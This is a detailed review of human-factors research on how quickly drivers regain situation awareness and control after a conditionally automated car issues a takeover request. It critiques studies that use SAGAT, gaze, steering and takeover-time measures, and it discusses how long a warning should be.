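With 32 drivers, a correlation has to reach about .35 in either direction to be significant. If the true correlation were .30, which researchers conventionally call medium, a study of this size would have only about a 39% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 85 drivers. Even a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −.35 to .35.

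Each total was tested against eight measures in two scenarios, and the lack of a significant correlation in any of the 16 tests is slightly stronger evidence than one such result would be. If all 16 true correlations were .30 and the tests were independent, at least one would almost certainly have been significant. But the tests overlap a great deal, because the same people drove both scenarios and hard braking raises both the maximum and the variability of deceleration. If the 16 tests were worth about four independent ones, the chance of finding no significant correlation would be about 14%. The study is therefore some evidence against a medium link with all eight measures, but very little evidence against a link with only one or two of them.

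The extra thinking time during the freeze probably weakened any link further, because it helped most those drivers who had known least.

Schwindt and colleagues then looked at the queries one at a time and found these significant correlations:

| Scenario | What the driver knew | Measure of performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The speed limit | Time to takeover | .43 |
| Accident | Whether there was a vehicle alongside | Time to takeover | −.40 |
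| Accident | The speed limit | Acceleration | −.35 |
| Accident | The speed limit | Deceleration | −.39 |
| Roadworks | Which lanes the roadworks affected | Time to takeover | .43 |
| Roadworks | Whether a lane change was necessary | Time to takeover | .45 |
| Roadworks | Whether there was a vehicle behind | Time to takeover | −.37 |

Chance alone could produce all seven, but five of them involve the time to takeover. Of the 336 possible correlations, 42 involve that measure, so chance would produce about two. It would produce five or more about 6% of the time if the tests were independent. The pattern may be real, but it was found only after the fact, so a new study would have to predict it in advance.

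If the correlations are real, they help explain why the totals predicted nothing. Drivers who knew about a vehicle beside or behind them took over earlier, while drivers who knew the speed limit or the state of the lanes took over later. A total combines both kinds of knowledge, so their opposite correlations with takeover time partly cancel out.

It is also unclear whether taking over late improved drivers' knowledge or resulted from it. Schwindt and colleagues suggest that drivers who took over late may have used the time to look around. For the lanes, they propose instead that drivers who had understood that they did not need to change lanes could let the car keep driving for a while.

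### What the wider evidence adds

Across many kinds of work, people with higher awareness tend to perform better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, the 2026 meta-analysis, found a moderate link between the two. Only some of its 265 results concern performance, and the rest cover seven factors that might influence awareness. Of these factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. The strength of the associations varied between studies, and six other characteristics explained some of that variation.

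The Darmstadt result is compatible with a moderate average, since a sample of 32 drivers would often fail to reveal one. But the average doesn't show that SAGAT predicts takeovers, because it combines different tasks. A nurse or an air traffic controller who has followed a situation for an hour is in a different position from a driver who looked up six seconds ago.

Recent studies of displays show more directly how SAGAT behaves in takeovers. In a video experiment with 18 young drivers, Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of head-up display. One showed simple graphics of the lane lines and the driver's own car, another showed a moving model of the surrounding traffic, and the third used augmented reality to lay markings over the real road. Each driver saw three clips that called for a takeover, one at each level of complexity, with a different display each time. The table gives the share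 of correct answers to the six queries and the reaction time, averaging the figures for men and women.

| Complexity | Simple graphics | Traffic model | Augmented reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67%, 0.67 s | 57%, 1.36 s | 93%, 0.90 s |
| Medium | 71%, 0.97 s | 59%, 1.73 s | 80%, 0.77 s |
| High | 64%, 0.78 s | 24%, 0.74 s | 84%, 0.60 s |

Overall, SAGAT scores differed clearly between the displays. Drivers scored highest with augmented reality and lowest with the traffic model, and they also reacted fastest with augmented reality and slowest with the traffic model. At first glance, the display that helped drivers know more also helped them respond sooner.

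The agreement does not hold within the complexity levels. In the high-complexity clip, people with the traffic model scored far below the others, yet they reacted about as quickly as people with simple graphics. In the medium-complexity clip, reaction times differed significantly between the traffic model and augmented reality, but SAGAT scores did not differ significantly between any of the displays. Across the nine combinations in the table, the correlation between score and reaction time is only about −.18. Leaving out the 24% result changes it to about −.59, so how closely awareness and speed appear to be related depends largely on one group of six people.

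The 24% score is close to what participants would get by guessing if each query had four options. They still pressed the key in about three-quarters of a second, because a car was drifting into their lane and they only had to notice that something was wrong.

The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of SAGAT. Each level of complexity had only one takeover clip, so differences between levels could come from complexity or from some other detail of the clips. People also had less time to take in the high-complexity scene, because the danger appeared after 3.5 seconds in that clip and after more than five seconds in the other two. The statistical analysis treats 54 sets of answers as if they came from 54 people, the error that Bakdash and colleagues found in other studies of awareness. The abstract describes the difference in reaction time between the traffic model and augmented reality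 as significant, but its P value was 0.09 and the paper's threshold was 0.05.

A larger study suggests that awareness matters more for some parts of a takeover than for others. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers complete nine takeovers each, and 466 of the takeovers were usable. The car asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have run into a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. The researchers varied the traffic from 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre and gave drivers memory tasks of varying difficulty. They trained machine-learning models to predict how each takeover went. Higher awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, which is how far the driver's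 ability exceeded the demands of the situation.

Liang and colleagues measured awareness with questions based on SART and with eye movements, so their study doesn't show whether SAGAT works. They also cite the 2013 Twente experiment as showing that more aware drivers take over more successfully, but they don't mention that one measure in that experiment did not show this.

Liang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Schwindt and colleagues' finding that drivers who understood the roadworks took over later. The difference may come from the instructions. Liang and colleagues told drivers to take over immediately. In Schwindt and colleagues' Darmstadt study, a countdown showed how much time was left, so drivers who understood the scene could wait.

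### How awareness and performance come apart

If a takeover is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds whatever they know, SAGAT scores cannot predict who will succeed. Schwindt and colleagues suspected that their takeovers were this easy. The roadworks scenario supports them, because drivers did not have to change lanes. Someone who stayed in lane and slowed down would have got through without knowing which lanes the roadworks affected.

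In other situations, one obvious response works for almost everybody, such as braking when the van brakes, and a driver can do that by reflex on hearing the takeover request. Knowing what is behind helps a driver who brakes hard, but that benefit would not appear in an experiment without a following vehicle.

Awareness can correlate only weakly with avoiding collisions, even when missing awareness causes every collision, because most drivers who lack it avoid a collision by luck. Suppose 60% of drivers know what is in the left lane and never pull out in front of another car. The other 40% don't know, half of them pull out, and there is a car in the way in one drive out of ten. Each driver who doesn't know then has a 5% chance of a collision, and the correlation between knowing and avoiding a collision is only about .17. In an experiment with 32 drivers, about 13 would not know, and there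 would be an even chance that none of them hit anything.

The performance measures can also be flawed. Researchers often treat a short takeover time as a success, but Schwindt and colleagues found that drivers who intervened sooner also braked harder (correlations of −.50 at the roadworks and −.45 at the accident). They interpreted this as an abrupt reaction that drivers then had to correct by accelerating. Liang and colleagues point out that hard braking after a quick takeover can also endanger the vehicles behind. If early takeovers can be worse than late ones, a correlation between awareness and takeover time, whether positive or negative, would not show whether awareness helps.

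Random measurement error weakens the observed correlation between SAGAT scores and takeover performance, even if SAGAT does measure awareness. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If awareness and performance truly correlate at .50 but each measure has a reliability of only .50, the expected observed correlation is .25. A study with 32 drivers would have only about a 28% chance of finding a correlation of that size statistically significant. One freeze and one takeover per scenario are unlikely to give very reliable scores for an individual driver.

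Schwindt and colleagues recommend a more refined assessment of the takeover, such as expert ratings of how well the driver controlled it. For the motorway scene, an experimenter could also record how close the driver came to the car on the left when pulling out. Unlike a count of collisions, that distance would distinguish a driver who waited for a safe gap from one who missed the other car by two metres.

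## How long does it take drivers to know what is around them?

The Department for Transport's 2025 review gives a range of about 3 to 20 seconds and calls the findings inconsistent, partly because the studies measured different things. Drivers on a real road took about 3 seconds on average to take back control, while people watching traffic on a screen needed about 20 seconds before they could judge other cars' speeds. Liang and colleagues found that awareness explained little more about takeover time once they had accounted for spare capacity, so takeover time is a poor substitute for a test of what the driver knows.

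The review also says that people in driving simulators need about 12 seconds to feel secure enough to drive. That figure comes from a pilot study in which seven people watched animated traffic on a screen and pressed the space bar when they felt they could safely take over, which may not be when they knew enough to do so.

### Lanes first, speeds last

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people at an engineering university 24 animated clips, each lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The clips showed the view from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, including all three mirrors. The car drove at about 100 km/h with four or six others around it. After each clip, participants placed cars on a view of the road from above and marked each one as slower than their own car, equally fast or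 faster. The method comes from Gugerty's driving experiments and resembles SAGAT, except that people rebuild the scene instead of answering separate queries.

Coster (2015), in *A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the average errors for the shortest and longest clips:

| Error | Four cars, 1 s | Four cars, 20 s | Six cars, 1 s | Six cars, 20 s |
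|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 14% | 1% | 19% | 6% |
| Distance along the road | 21.2 m | 15.9 m | 19.9 m | 14.4 m |
| Relative speed marked wrongly | 65% | 21% | 61% | 33% |

After only one second, people placed nearly the right number of cars, but their speed judgements were close to guesswork. Someone choosing at random among the three speed options would be wrong 67% of the time. Corrected for guessing, the share of speeds people knew is k = (3p − 1)/2, where p is the share they got right. With four cars, k rises from about 2% after one second to 69% after 20 seconds. With six cars, it rises from about 9% to only 50%.

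People were quickest to learn which lane a car was in. Errors in sideways position shrank between 1 and 3 seconds but did not shrink significantly after that. Errors in overall position kept shrinking up to about 12 seconds, and speed errors were still falling between 12 and 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can follow them, and that speed is visible only as a change in the scene.

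Half of the participants saw a longer version of each clip with exactly the same ending. They made smaller speed errors in 23 of the 24 scenes, so the scenes themselves don't explain these results.

For the number of cars, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between 7 and 20 seconds, and Lu later summarised the study as showing that drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the number of cars and their locations. Seven seconds is probably too short. Because the researchers made 15 comparisons for each measure, they required p < .0033. The effect size they report for 7 against 20 seconds corresponds to p ≈ .005, just above that threshold, and the one for 7 against 12 seconds corresponds to a p-value below it. Drivers were still getting better at counting the cars after 7 seconds, though the gains were small by then.

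Drivers may need less than the 20 seconds for speeds in many real situations. The other cars in the clips were at most 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own car, and some differed by only 4.5 km/h. In the motorway scene, the car on the left is 36 km/h faster, four times the largest difference in the experiment, so a driver should notice the difference much sooner.

Participants also rated whether each clip had been long enough. Those who felt they had too little time were not reliably less accurate. This is a reason to doubt the pilot study's 12 seconds as a measure of knowledge.

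Placing the cars took time, and some participants may have forgotten parts of the scene while they did it. Lu and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis in which Gugerty found that people forgot where cars were while reporting their positions. Endsley had found no such forgetting among pilots.

### When one of the cars is a danger

Nothing dangerous happened in those clips. The doctoral thesis *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) describes a follow-up with 32 people in which the car ahead braked to a standstill in some clips. By the end of those clips, it was about 20 metres away, too close for braking alone to prevent a crash, and other cars sometimes blocked one or both neighbouring lanes. Participants had five seconds to choose between doing nothing, moving left, moving right and braking, and then they rebuilt the scene.

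A hazard made almost no difference to how accurately people rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips, where they misplaced cars by more when there was a hazard. They had apparently used that second to look at the car in front. Only 10% were looking in the rear-view mirror when the one-second clips with a hazard ended, compared with 48% when there was no hazard.

Decisions were impaired more. In clips of 3 to 9 seconds, people chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75 to 80% when there was one. Longer viewing times did not help, probably because people could see which lanes were blocked only near the end of a clip.

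People who made better decisions judged the cars' speeds more accurately (a correlation of −.43 between correct decisions and speed errors), but they did not count or place the cars more accurately. This was one of many correlations, and it did not meet the thesis's strict threshold for significance. If this result holds up, the cars' speeds, which take drivers longest to learn, are also the most useful thing to know when deciding what to do.

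When a car blocked the left lane and the right lane was free, participants correctly moved right in 90 of 126 cases. In 9% of those 90 cases, they did not afterwards place a car close by on the left. Lu interprets this kind of mismatch as a gap between what people act on and what they can recall. But "close by" meant within 10 metres along the road, and people in the earlier experiment misplaced cars by more than that on average, so some of these participants may have remembered the car but placed it too far forward or back.

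### Leaving the motorway

Tan and Zhang's 2021 conference paper, *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, reports SAGAT scores from their motorway-exit experiment separately for each level of awareness. At each level, participants answered one query each about the car ahead, a car in the next lane, their own car's speed and its turn signal. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

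| Time budget | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 8 s | 48% | 68% | 58% |
| 10 s | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| 12 s | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| 14 s | 72% | 68% | 66% |
| 16 s | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| 18 s | 88% | 75% | 71% |
| 20 s | 78% | 69% | 69% |
| 25 s | 83% | 71% | 64% |
| 30 s | 81% | 67% | 77% |
| 45 s | 83% | 70% | 68% |
| 60 s | 80% | 56% | 66% |

Level 1 scores rise until the budget reaches 16 to 18 seconds and then stay around 80%. Level 2 and 3 scores do not follow this pattern. Tan and Zhang conclude that the benefit of a longer budget for overall awareness levels off at 16 to 30 seconds, and they recommend issuing requests 16 to 60 seconds before an exit.

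The upper end of that recommendation depends on a statistical adjustment. With a 60-second budget, participants answered 67% of all queries correctly, slightly fewer than with 12 or 14 seconds. The 60-second budget scores higher only after the researchers adjust for how much time was left when the driver took over. In their model, each second left before the exit lowers the score by 0.56 percentage points, so the adjustment between a driver who takes over with 45 seconds left and one who takes over with 5 is about 22 points. The adjusted scores estimate how aware drivers might be if they all took over at the same point before the exit. In the unadjusted scores, which measure what drivers knew when they actually took over, a minute's notice was not clearly better than 12 seconds.

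The peak at 16 seconds also calls for caution, because the driving scene changed with the time budget and the 16-second questions may have been easier. In the 16-second scene, the car was already travelling at the exit's speed limit, so the driver didn't need to brake. In the scenes for 6, 45 and 60 seconds, the car was going too fast.

Tan and Zhang also left out drives in which the participant missed the exit, and a few with technical problems. Only 20 of the 30 participants remained in the 8-second condition. If those who missed the exit were the least aware, the scores for short budgets are too high and the benefit of extra time is larger than the table shows.

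Scores were lower in the first two drives than in later ones. Tan and Zhang suspect that participants learned what they would be asked about and began to look for it, as Franz and colleagues had proposed for theirs. The averages therefore probably overstate what an unprepared driver would know.

### Looking for what is hidden

Other researchers have tested whether drivers notice latent hazards, which are places where a danger could appear but has not yet. For example, a truck parked before a pedestrian crossing may hide somebody about to step out. A driver who looks towards the front of the truck has probably understood this risk as well as seen the truck. An eye tracker records the glance, so researchers don't have to stop the simulation.

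In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) told drivers in a simulator to do another task without looking up while the car drove itself. A tone signalled them to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. A comparison group drove manually throughout. This group detected nearly 40% more hazards than the drivers who had four seconds, and drivers taking over needed at least eight seconds to do as well as the manual group.

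The researchers tested only four delays, so drivers could catch up at any point between six and eight seconds, or later if the experiment missed a small remaining difference at eight seconds. Still, comparing drivers with people who had been driving all along gives "enough" awareness a clear meaning, which the video experiments lack.

Lu cites similar evidence from a Dutch simulator study by Vlakveld and colleagues (2018). Fifty people played a computer game on a tablet while the car drove itself, and received a takeover request before each of eight latent hazards. The group given four seconds before they had to drive manually looked at 29% of the hazards, and the group given six seconds looked at 47%, a significant difference. Even with six seconds, drivers missed more than half of the hazards, but the study had no group that drove manually throughout, so it doesn't show how many an attentive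 driver would have noticed.

Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic, concluding in *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* that six seconds' warning is sufficient. Before the warning, their 21 drivers, aged about 21 on average, played solitaire, read, held a mock phone conversation or had no other task. They noticed about as many hazards after a task as without one.

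The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Every driver had six seconds, and the people without a task had also been riding in a car that drove itself, so all four conditions could have produced equally poor awareness. Each driver also met only two hazards per condition, so each condition has at most 42 observations. If drivers noticed half of the hazards, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions would extend about 21 percentage points either way, even if all the observations were independent. The study shows that the tasks had no very large effect, but not whether six seconds is enough.

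### Why the answers differ

The studies measure time from different moments. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people were already looking at the screen when the clip began, so they could spend all seven seconds looking. In Tan and Zhang's, the time budget began while people were playing a game on their phones, and they chose when to stop looking and take over. A driver with a 16-second budget may have spent three seconds putting the phone down, then looked for only five seconds before taking over. The 16-second figure therefore doesn't contradict the shorter times from the video clips.

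They also require different knowledge. Placing six cars on a map is harder than knowing whether the left lane is free, and a driver about to brake may have little use for the position of a car 100 metres ahead. Gugerty found that people remembered fewer details as the number of cars grew, but remembered the most hazardous cars best. Averaging the error over all the cars may therefore make drivers seem less prepared than they are.

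Drivers also need more time in denser traffic. In Coster's data, people still marked a third of the speeds wrongly after 20 seconds when there were six cars, compared with a fifth when there were four. Lu and colleagues concluded that no single time budget can suit every situation, because the time drivers need depends strongly on the traffic. Later work has not produced a simple rule either. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) offers only a qualitative relationship between time budget, takeover time and outcome as a basis for designing budgets.

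The effect of using video instead of a simulator is less clear. A small screen makes distances hard to judge, which should slow people down, but viewers don't have to put anything away or steer. Evidence on whether controlling the car helps is mixed. In Gugerty's experiments, people who controlled the simulated car remembered hazardous cars better than people who only watched, but Lu and colleagues also cite a 2015 study in which people detected hazards later when they were driving.

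Doing another task before a takeover request takes drivers' eyes off the road, but it may also keep them awake. The Department for Transport describes an experiment in which people who read a text aloud right up to an unplanned takeover had more collisions than people with no distraction. In another experiment, 6% of those who read or watched videos showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 27% of those who had to supervise the car.

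Recent experiments still differ in what drivers do before taking over. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), participants monitored the road during 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving and had no other task. The paper warns that a reminder can catch a driver's attention but leave too little time to reconstruct the situation. However, a bored driver who has been watching the road starts with a different awareness of the situation than one who looks up from a book. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes takeover performance as depending on awareness together with task demands and the driver's available mental resources.

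Experience probably shortens the time. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, point out that Samuel and colleagues' eight seconds came from younger drivers, and found that experienced drivers needed less time. Lu and colleagues also found that participants who drove more often made smaller errors in position and speed. Since most of these studies relied on students or other young people, their results may be too pessimistic for a driver with 20 years' experience. They provide little evidence about older drivers, whose memory may be worse but who have more experience.

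### The shape of the curve

Awareness grows along several curves, some much steeper than others:

| What the driver knows | Level | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Which lane a car is in | 1 | Mostly within 3 s of looking |
| How many cars there are | 1 | Fast at first, with small gains after 7 s |
| How far away they are | 1 | Up to about 12 s of looking |
| Whether they are faster or slower | 1, and needed for 3 | Still improving at 20 s when differences are small |
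| Where a hidden hazard might appear | Mainly 2 and 3 | Similar to manual driving after a warning of about 8 s |
| What the scene at an exit means and requires | 2 and 3 | No clear curve |

The Twente experiments, with periods of 1.25 to 2.25 seconds, cover only the steep beginning of these curves.

A simple model of such a curve is K(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ), where K is the share of facts a driver knows after looking for t seconds and τ determines how quickly that share grows. A small τ makes the curve rise steeply and flatten early. For the speeds of four surrounding cars, the estimate of 69% after 20 seconds gives τ ≈ 17 seconds. The model predicts that people know about 6% of the speeds after one second, not far from the 2% estimated from their answers, and about a third after seven seconds. With six cars, τ is about 29 seconds, and people would know only about a fifth of the speeds after seven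 seconds. These figures are rough because each curve is fitted to a single point and assumes that people would eventually learn every speed.

These studies don't support such a curve for levels 2 and 3. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment mainly measured level 1. Projection depends partly on relative speed, but they never asked what would happen next, and no car changed lanes or speed. Tan and Zhang wrote queries for all three levels, but their level 3 queries were about what the driver needed to do, such as brake or signal, which is a decision rather than a projection.

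Glances at latent hazards come closer to testing comprehension and projection, but it is unclear from a glance which of the two prompted it, or whether the driver was just looking around. The Department for Transport's own simulator study, with 97 people, used changes of speed as a sign of comprehension. Drivers were supposed to slow down for roadworks and speed up when a traffic jam cleared. These changes show whether drivers responded appropriately, but a driver can slow down because the van ahead is braking, without understanding that there are roadworks.

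An experiment could fill the gap by combining the fixed viewing times of Lu and colleagues with real projection queries. After watching a clip for 1, 3, 7, 12 or 20 seconds, each participant would predict whether the car on the left was about to draw alongside. The experimenter would vary that car's speed from clip to clip so that participants could not answer from its lane alone. Other participants would say why the van was braking, with the yellow sign still visible in some clips and already passed in others.

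The driver in the motorway scene who starts to steer three seconds after the request probably knows that there is a car in the left lane, if they spent most of that time looking at the road and the mirrors. It is much less certain that they have noticed how fast the car is approaching, although a speed difference of 36 km/h should be easier to see than any in the clips. The studies so far give no basis for estimating whether the driver has understood that the lane ahead is about to close.

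## What do gaze, steering and takeover times add?

After a takeover request, a driver has to look at the road, take hold of the wheel, steer steadily and find out what the other traffic is doing. Researchers can time the first three with cameras and sensors, in simulators or on real roads, without the freeze that SAGAT requires. Their results differ widely, partly because some start timing at the request and others only when the driver takes over or the automation switches off.

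| What recovers | Timed from | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | Takeover request | About 2 s in simulators, 3 s on a test track |
| Usual share of time looking at the road | Takeover request | About 15 s |
| First deliberate steering or braking | Takeover request | 2.7 s on average |
| Steady steering | Driver taking over | About 8 s in one study |
| Steady steering | Automation switching off | 35 to 40 s in another |

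Drivers need a hand on the wheel to steer, so they usually have one there within about three seconds. There is no single time by which drivers know the scene, because they learn which lane a car is in much sooner than how fast it is going.

### The request can draw the eyes away from the road

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, tested 30 Volvo employees on a public road in Gothenburg. Someone in the back seat drove the car with a hidden wheel and pedals so that it seemed to drive itself. Participants could use a phone or read a magazine. Each of the four automated stretches lasted four to six minutes and ended with a take-over request, given as a tone and a message on the instrument display behind the wheel. The driver then had six seconds to take over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel.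 The researchers recorded where drivers looked every tenth of a second, from 30 seconds before each request to 30 seconds after it.

During automated driving, participants looked at the road ahead about 41% of the time, compared with 75% during manual driving. Most of their looks away were short, but 7% lasted more than 20 seconds and one lasted about five minutes.

The takeover request at first made drivers look at the road less. When it came, 37% were looking ahead, but one second later only 8% were. Most had turned to the instrument display, where a shrinking bar showed how much time they had left. In three-quarters of the takeovers, drivers looked at that display at least twice within the six seconds. It took about 15 seconds after the request for them to look ahead as much as in manual driving, and they showed no clear improvement over the four takeovers.

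Drivers typically looked at the road for 34% of the first six seconds, or about two seconds. Someone who takes over after 2.7 seconds may therefore have looked at it for less than one second. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people who had watched traffic for one second judged the other cars' relative speeds hardly better than chance. The comparison is rough because some of the drivers in Gothenburg had been looking at the road just before the request. Even so, a driver in the motorway scene who starts to steer after three seconds could have spent most of that time looking at the dashboard.

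Earlier studies cited by Pipkorn and colleagues timed only the driver's first look at the road. This measure overestimates attention, because a driver can glance up and then look down again.

Drivers in Gothenburg were slow to look back at the road partly because of how the takeover request was designed. A countdown behind the wheel draws the eyes in a way that a spoken message might not. The requests also came at planned points, such as motorway exits, where drivers had no hazard to search for. They might look up sooner in an emergency.

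The measure also counted only glances ahead, so a glance at the left-hand mirror would lower it. A normal share therefore does not show that drivers have checked the other lanes.

### Why a fast takeover says so little

The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that researchers define takeover time in two ways. Some stop timing at the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others stop at the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The review uses the second definition.

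In an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four carmakers, the average was only 1.14 seconds.

Some of the studies in the review found that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The information they need varies much more with the traffic and the reason for the takeover request.

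A slow takeover is also hard to interpret. Drivers who get more warning tend to take over later and drive better afterwards. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers took significantly longer to resume control in non-emergencies if they had been reading a newspaper. They may have spent the extra time putting the newspaper down or looking around. A SAGAT freeze at the moment of takeover could help show which.

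### When does the steering settle?

The figure of up to 40 seconds to regain full control comes from *Transition to manual* by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014). They tested 46 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) and reported results for 37, though they also write that 12 drivers had missing data, which would leave 34. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the middle of the road for at least ten seconds. In both cases the driver steered for a minute before the automation came back on.

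Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after taking over. The number then rose sharply and levelled off only after 35 to 40 seconds. The car's side-to-side movement in its lane followed a similar pattern. The researchers took the low initial values to mean that drivers had not yet properly resumed control, so making few corrections right after a takeover is not a sign of good steering.

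Drivers did better when the automation switched off at a fixed time. When it switched off after they had looked away for a long time, their gaze remained unsettled for up to 40 seconds. By the third such switch-off, about half of the drivers had learned to keep the automation running by watching the road.

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found much shorter times. They combined 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments on a city route. Drivers played a number puzzle on a phone and usually had five seconds' warning. Steering settled about eight seconds after the driver took over, and speed after eight to ten. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, so both settled roughly 11 to 13 seconds after the request.

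The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gruden and colleagues treated a measure as settled once its value no longer differed significantly from its value in any later period. Their last period began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have found a settling time of 35 seconds. Their drivers were also going more slowly, and the steering depended on the task, since one takeover request came before a lane change at a complicated junction and another before parking.

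Neither study compared these drivers with people who had been driving manually, so "settled" means that the steering had stopped changing, not that it was back to normal. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after a takeover. They also cite three studies in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control, on average after 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds.

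Steering measures are useful because they reflect a driver's feel for the car, which SAGAT can hardly measure. But a driver can keep perfectly to the middle lane without knowing about the car on the left, and steering may not reveal this until the driver pulls out.

### Five seconds' warning or fifty

If drivers need time to understand the scene, a much longer warning should help. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues compared warnings of 5 and 50 seconds in a simulator at the University of Nottingham. Sixteen people each had each warning twice, once after playing Tetris on a tablet and once without a game. The car followed a traffic jam at 40 mph (64 km/h), which cleared just before the automation switched off. Participants could not take over early, so, unlike in Tan and Zhang's experiment, the length of the warning alone determined when they started to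 drive.

Drivers sped up sooner after the 50-second warning than after the short one. They averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph, though the gap had almost closed by the end of that minute. Because drivers adjusted to the open road faster after the longer warning, Pampel and colleagues concluded that it had given them better awareness.

That conclusion needs more evidence. Drivers who speed up have probably noticed that the road ahead is clear, but they may know nothing about the traffic behind them. They may also have sped up sooner because they had been waiting for almost a minute. The researchers analysed gaze only after the handover, so their data do not show whether drivers used the 50 seconds to study the road or to finish the game. After the handover, the length of the warning made no significant difference to how widely drivers looked around or how long they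 looked at each point. A freeze just before the automation switched off would have tested awareness directly.

Surprisingly, drivers who had not played the game were less steady in their lane at first, and after the short warning they took up to 25 seconds to settle. Those who had played showed no clear change over the minute. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept people alert, or that those without a game had tried to switch off the automation by turning the wheel. According to the paper's abstract, drivers without the game also controlled their speed better, but the analysis found no significant effect of the game on any measure of speed.

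### How much time is enough?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reviews 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025. It concludes that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. Researchers recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use seven seconds, but the review cites one study in which drivers had low awareness with that budget and another that found it too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Researchers in a third study considered seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

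Researchers also judge time budgets by different standards. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15 because of how the takeover felt. In another, researchers wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and they accepted 10 seconds.

The review proposes to set the budget in two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver starts to steer or brake. In the studies that recommended a budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. In one experiment that compared buffers of three to six seconds, drivers needed at least four seconds to keep the collision rate below a preset limit.

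Averages like these don't show that a few drivers take far longer than the rest to take over. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times. Half of the drivers would take over within about 2.4 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.5 seconds, and the slowest one in 100 would need nearly eight seconds or more. With a seven-second time budget, the slowest one in 100 would reach the closed lane before starting to steer.

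The review describes an upside-down U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time and then slowly get worse. The curve is a sketch, not a fit to data, and its outcome combines safety, comfort and efficiency. The reviewers expect safety to stay high on the downward side, where drivers mainly become less comfortable, though some may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The curve is therefore not evidence that drivers with a longer warning know less.

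A car could adapt the budget to its driver by predicting the takeover time from posture, gaze and traffic, but this predicts when the driver will act, not when they will understand the scene. Someone who always grabs the wheel at once would get the shortest warning, although they might need the most time to look around. The reviewers want a larger buffer in dense traffic or when the driver is mentally busy, but they acknowledge that researchers have hardly tested how large it should be. SAGAT could help determine its size. If freezes showed that most drivers know about the left lane only after nine seconds, a three-second takeover time would call for a buffer of at least six seconds.

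### Waking a sleeping driver

Sleeping in a Level 3 car is misuse, but some drivers will do it, and future cars may allow it. People who have just woken up suffer from sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and slow thinking.

In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to sleep in a driving simulator for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes. The participants had slept only about four hours the night before. The seat tilted back while the car drove itself and came upright at the takeover request, which gave them 30 seconds to respond. Takeover times averaged 16.4 seconds, about six times the average in the wider literature, though this may partly reflect the time the seat took to move.

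The researchers used brain recordings to measure how deeply each driver had been sleeping just before the request. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that drivers were slowest after waking from the lightest stage of sleep. Those who woke from deeper sleep were not significantly slower than drivers who had already been awake, but they made more driving errors. Judging drivers by takeover time would therefore have meant identifying the wrong group as the most impaired. The evidence is limited because only ten awakenings were from the lightest stage and the researchers could not assign people to a stage.

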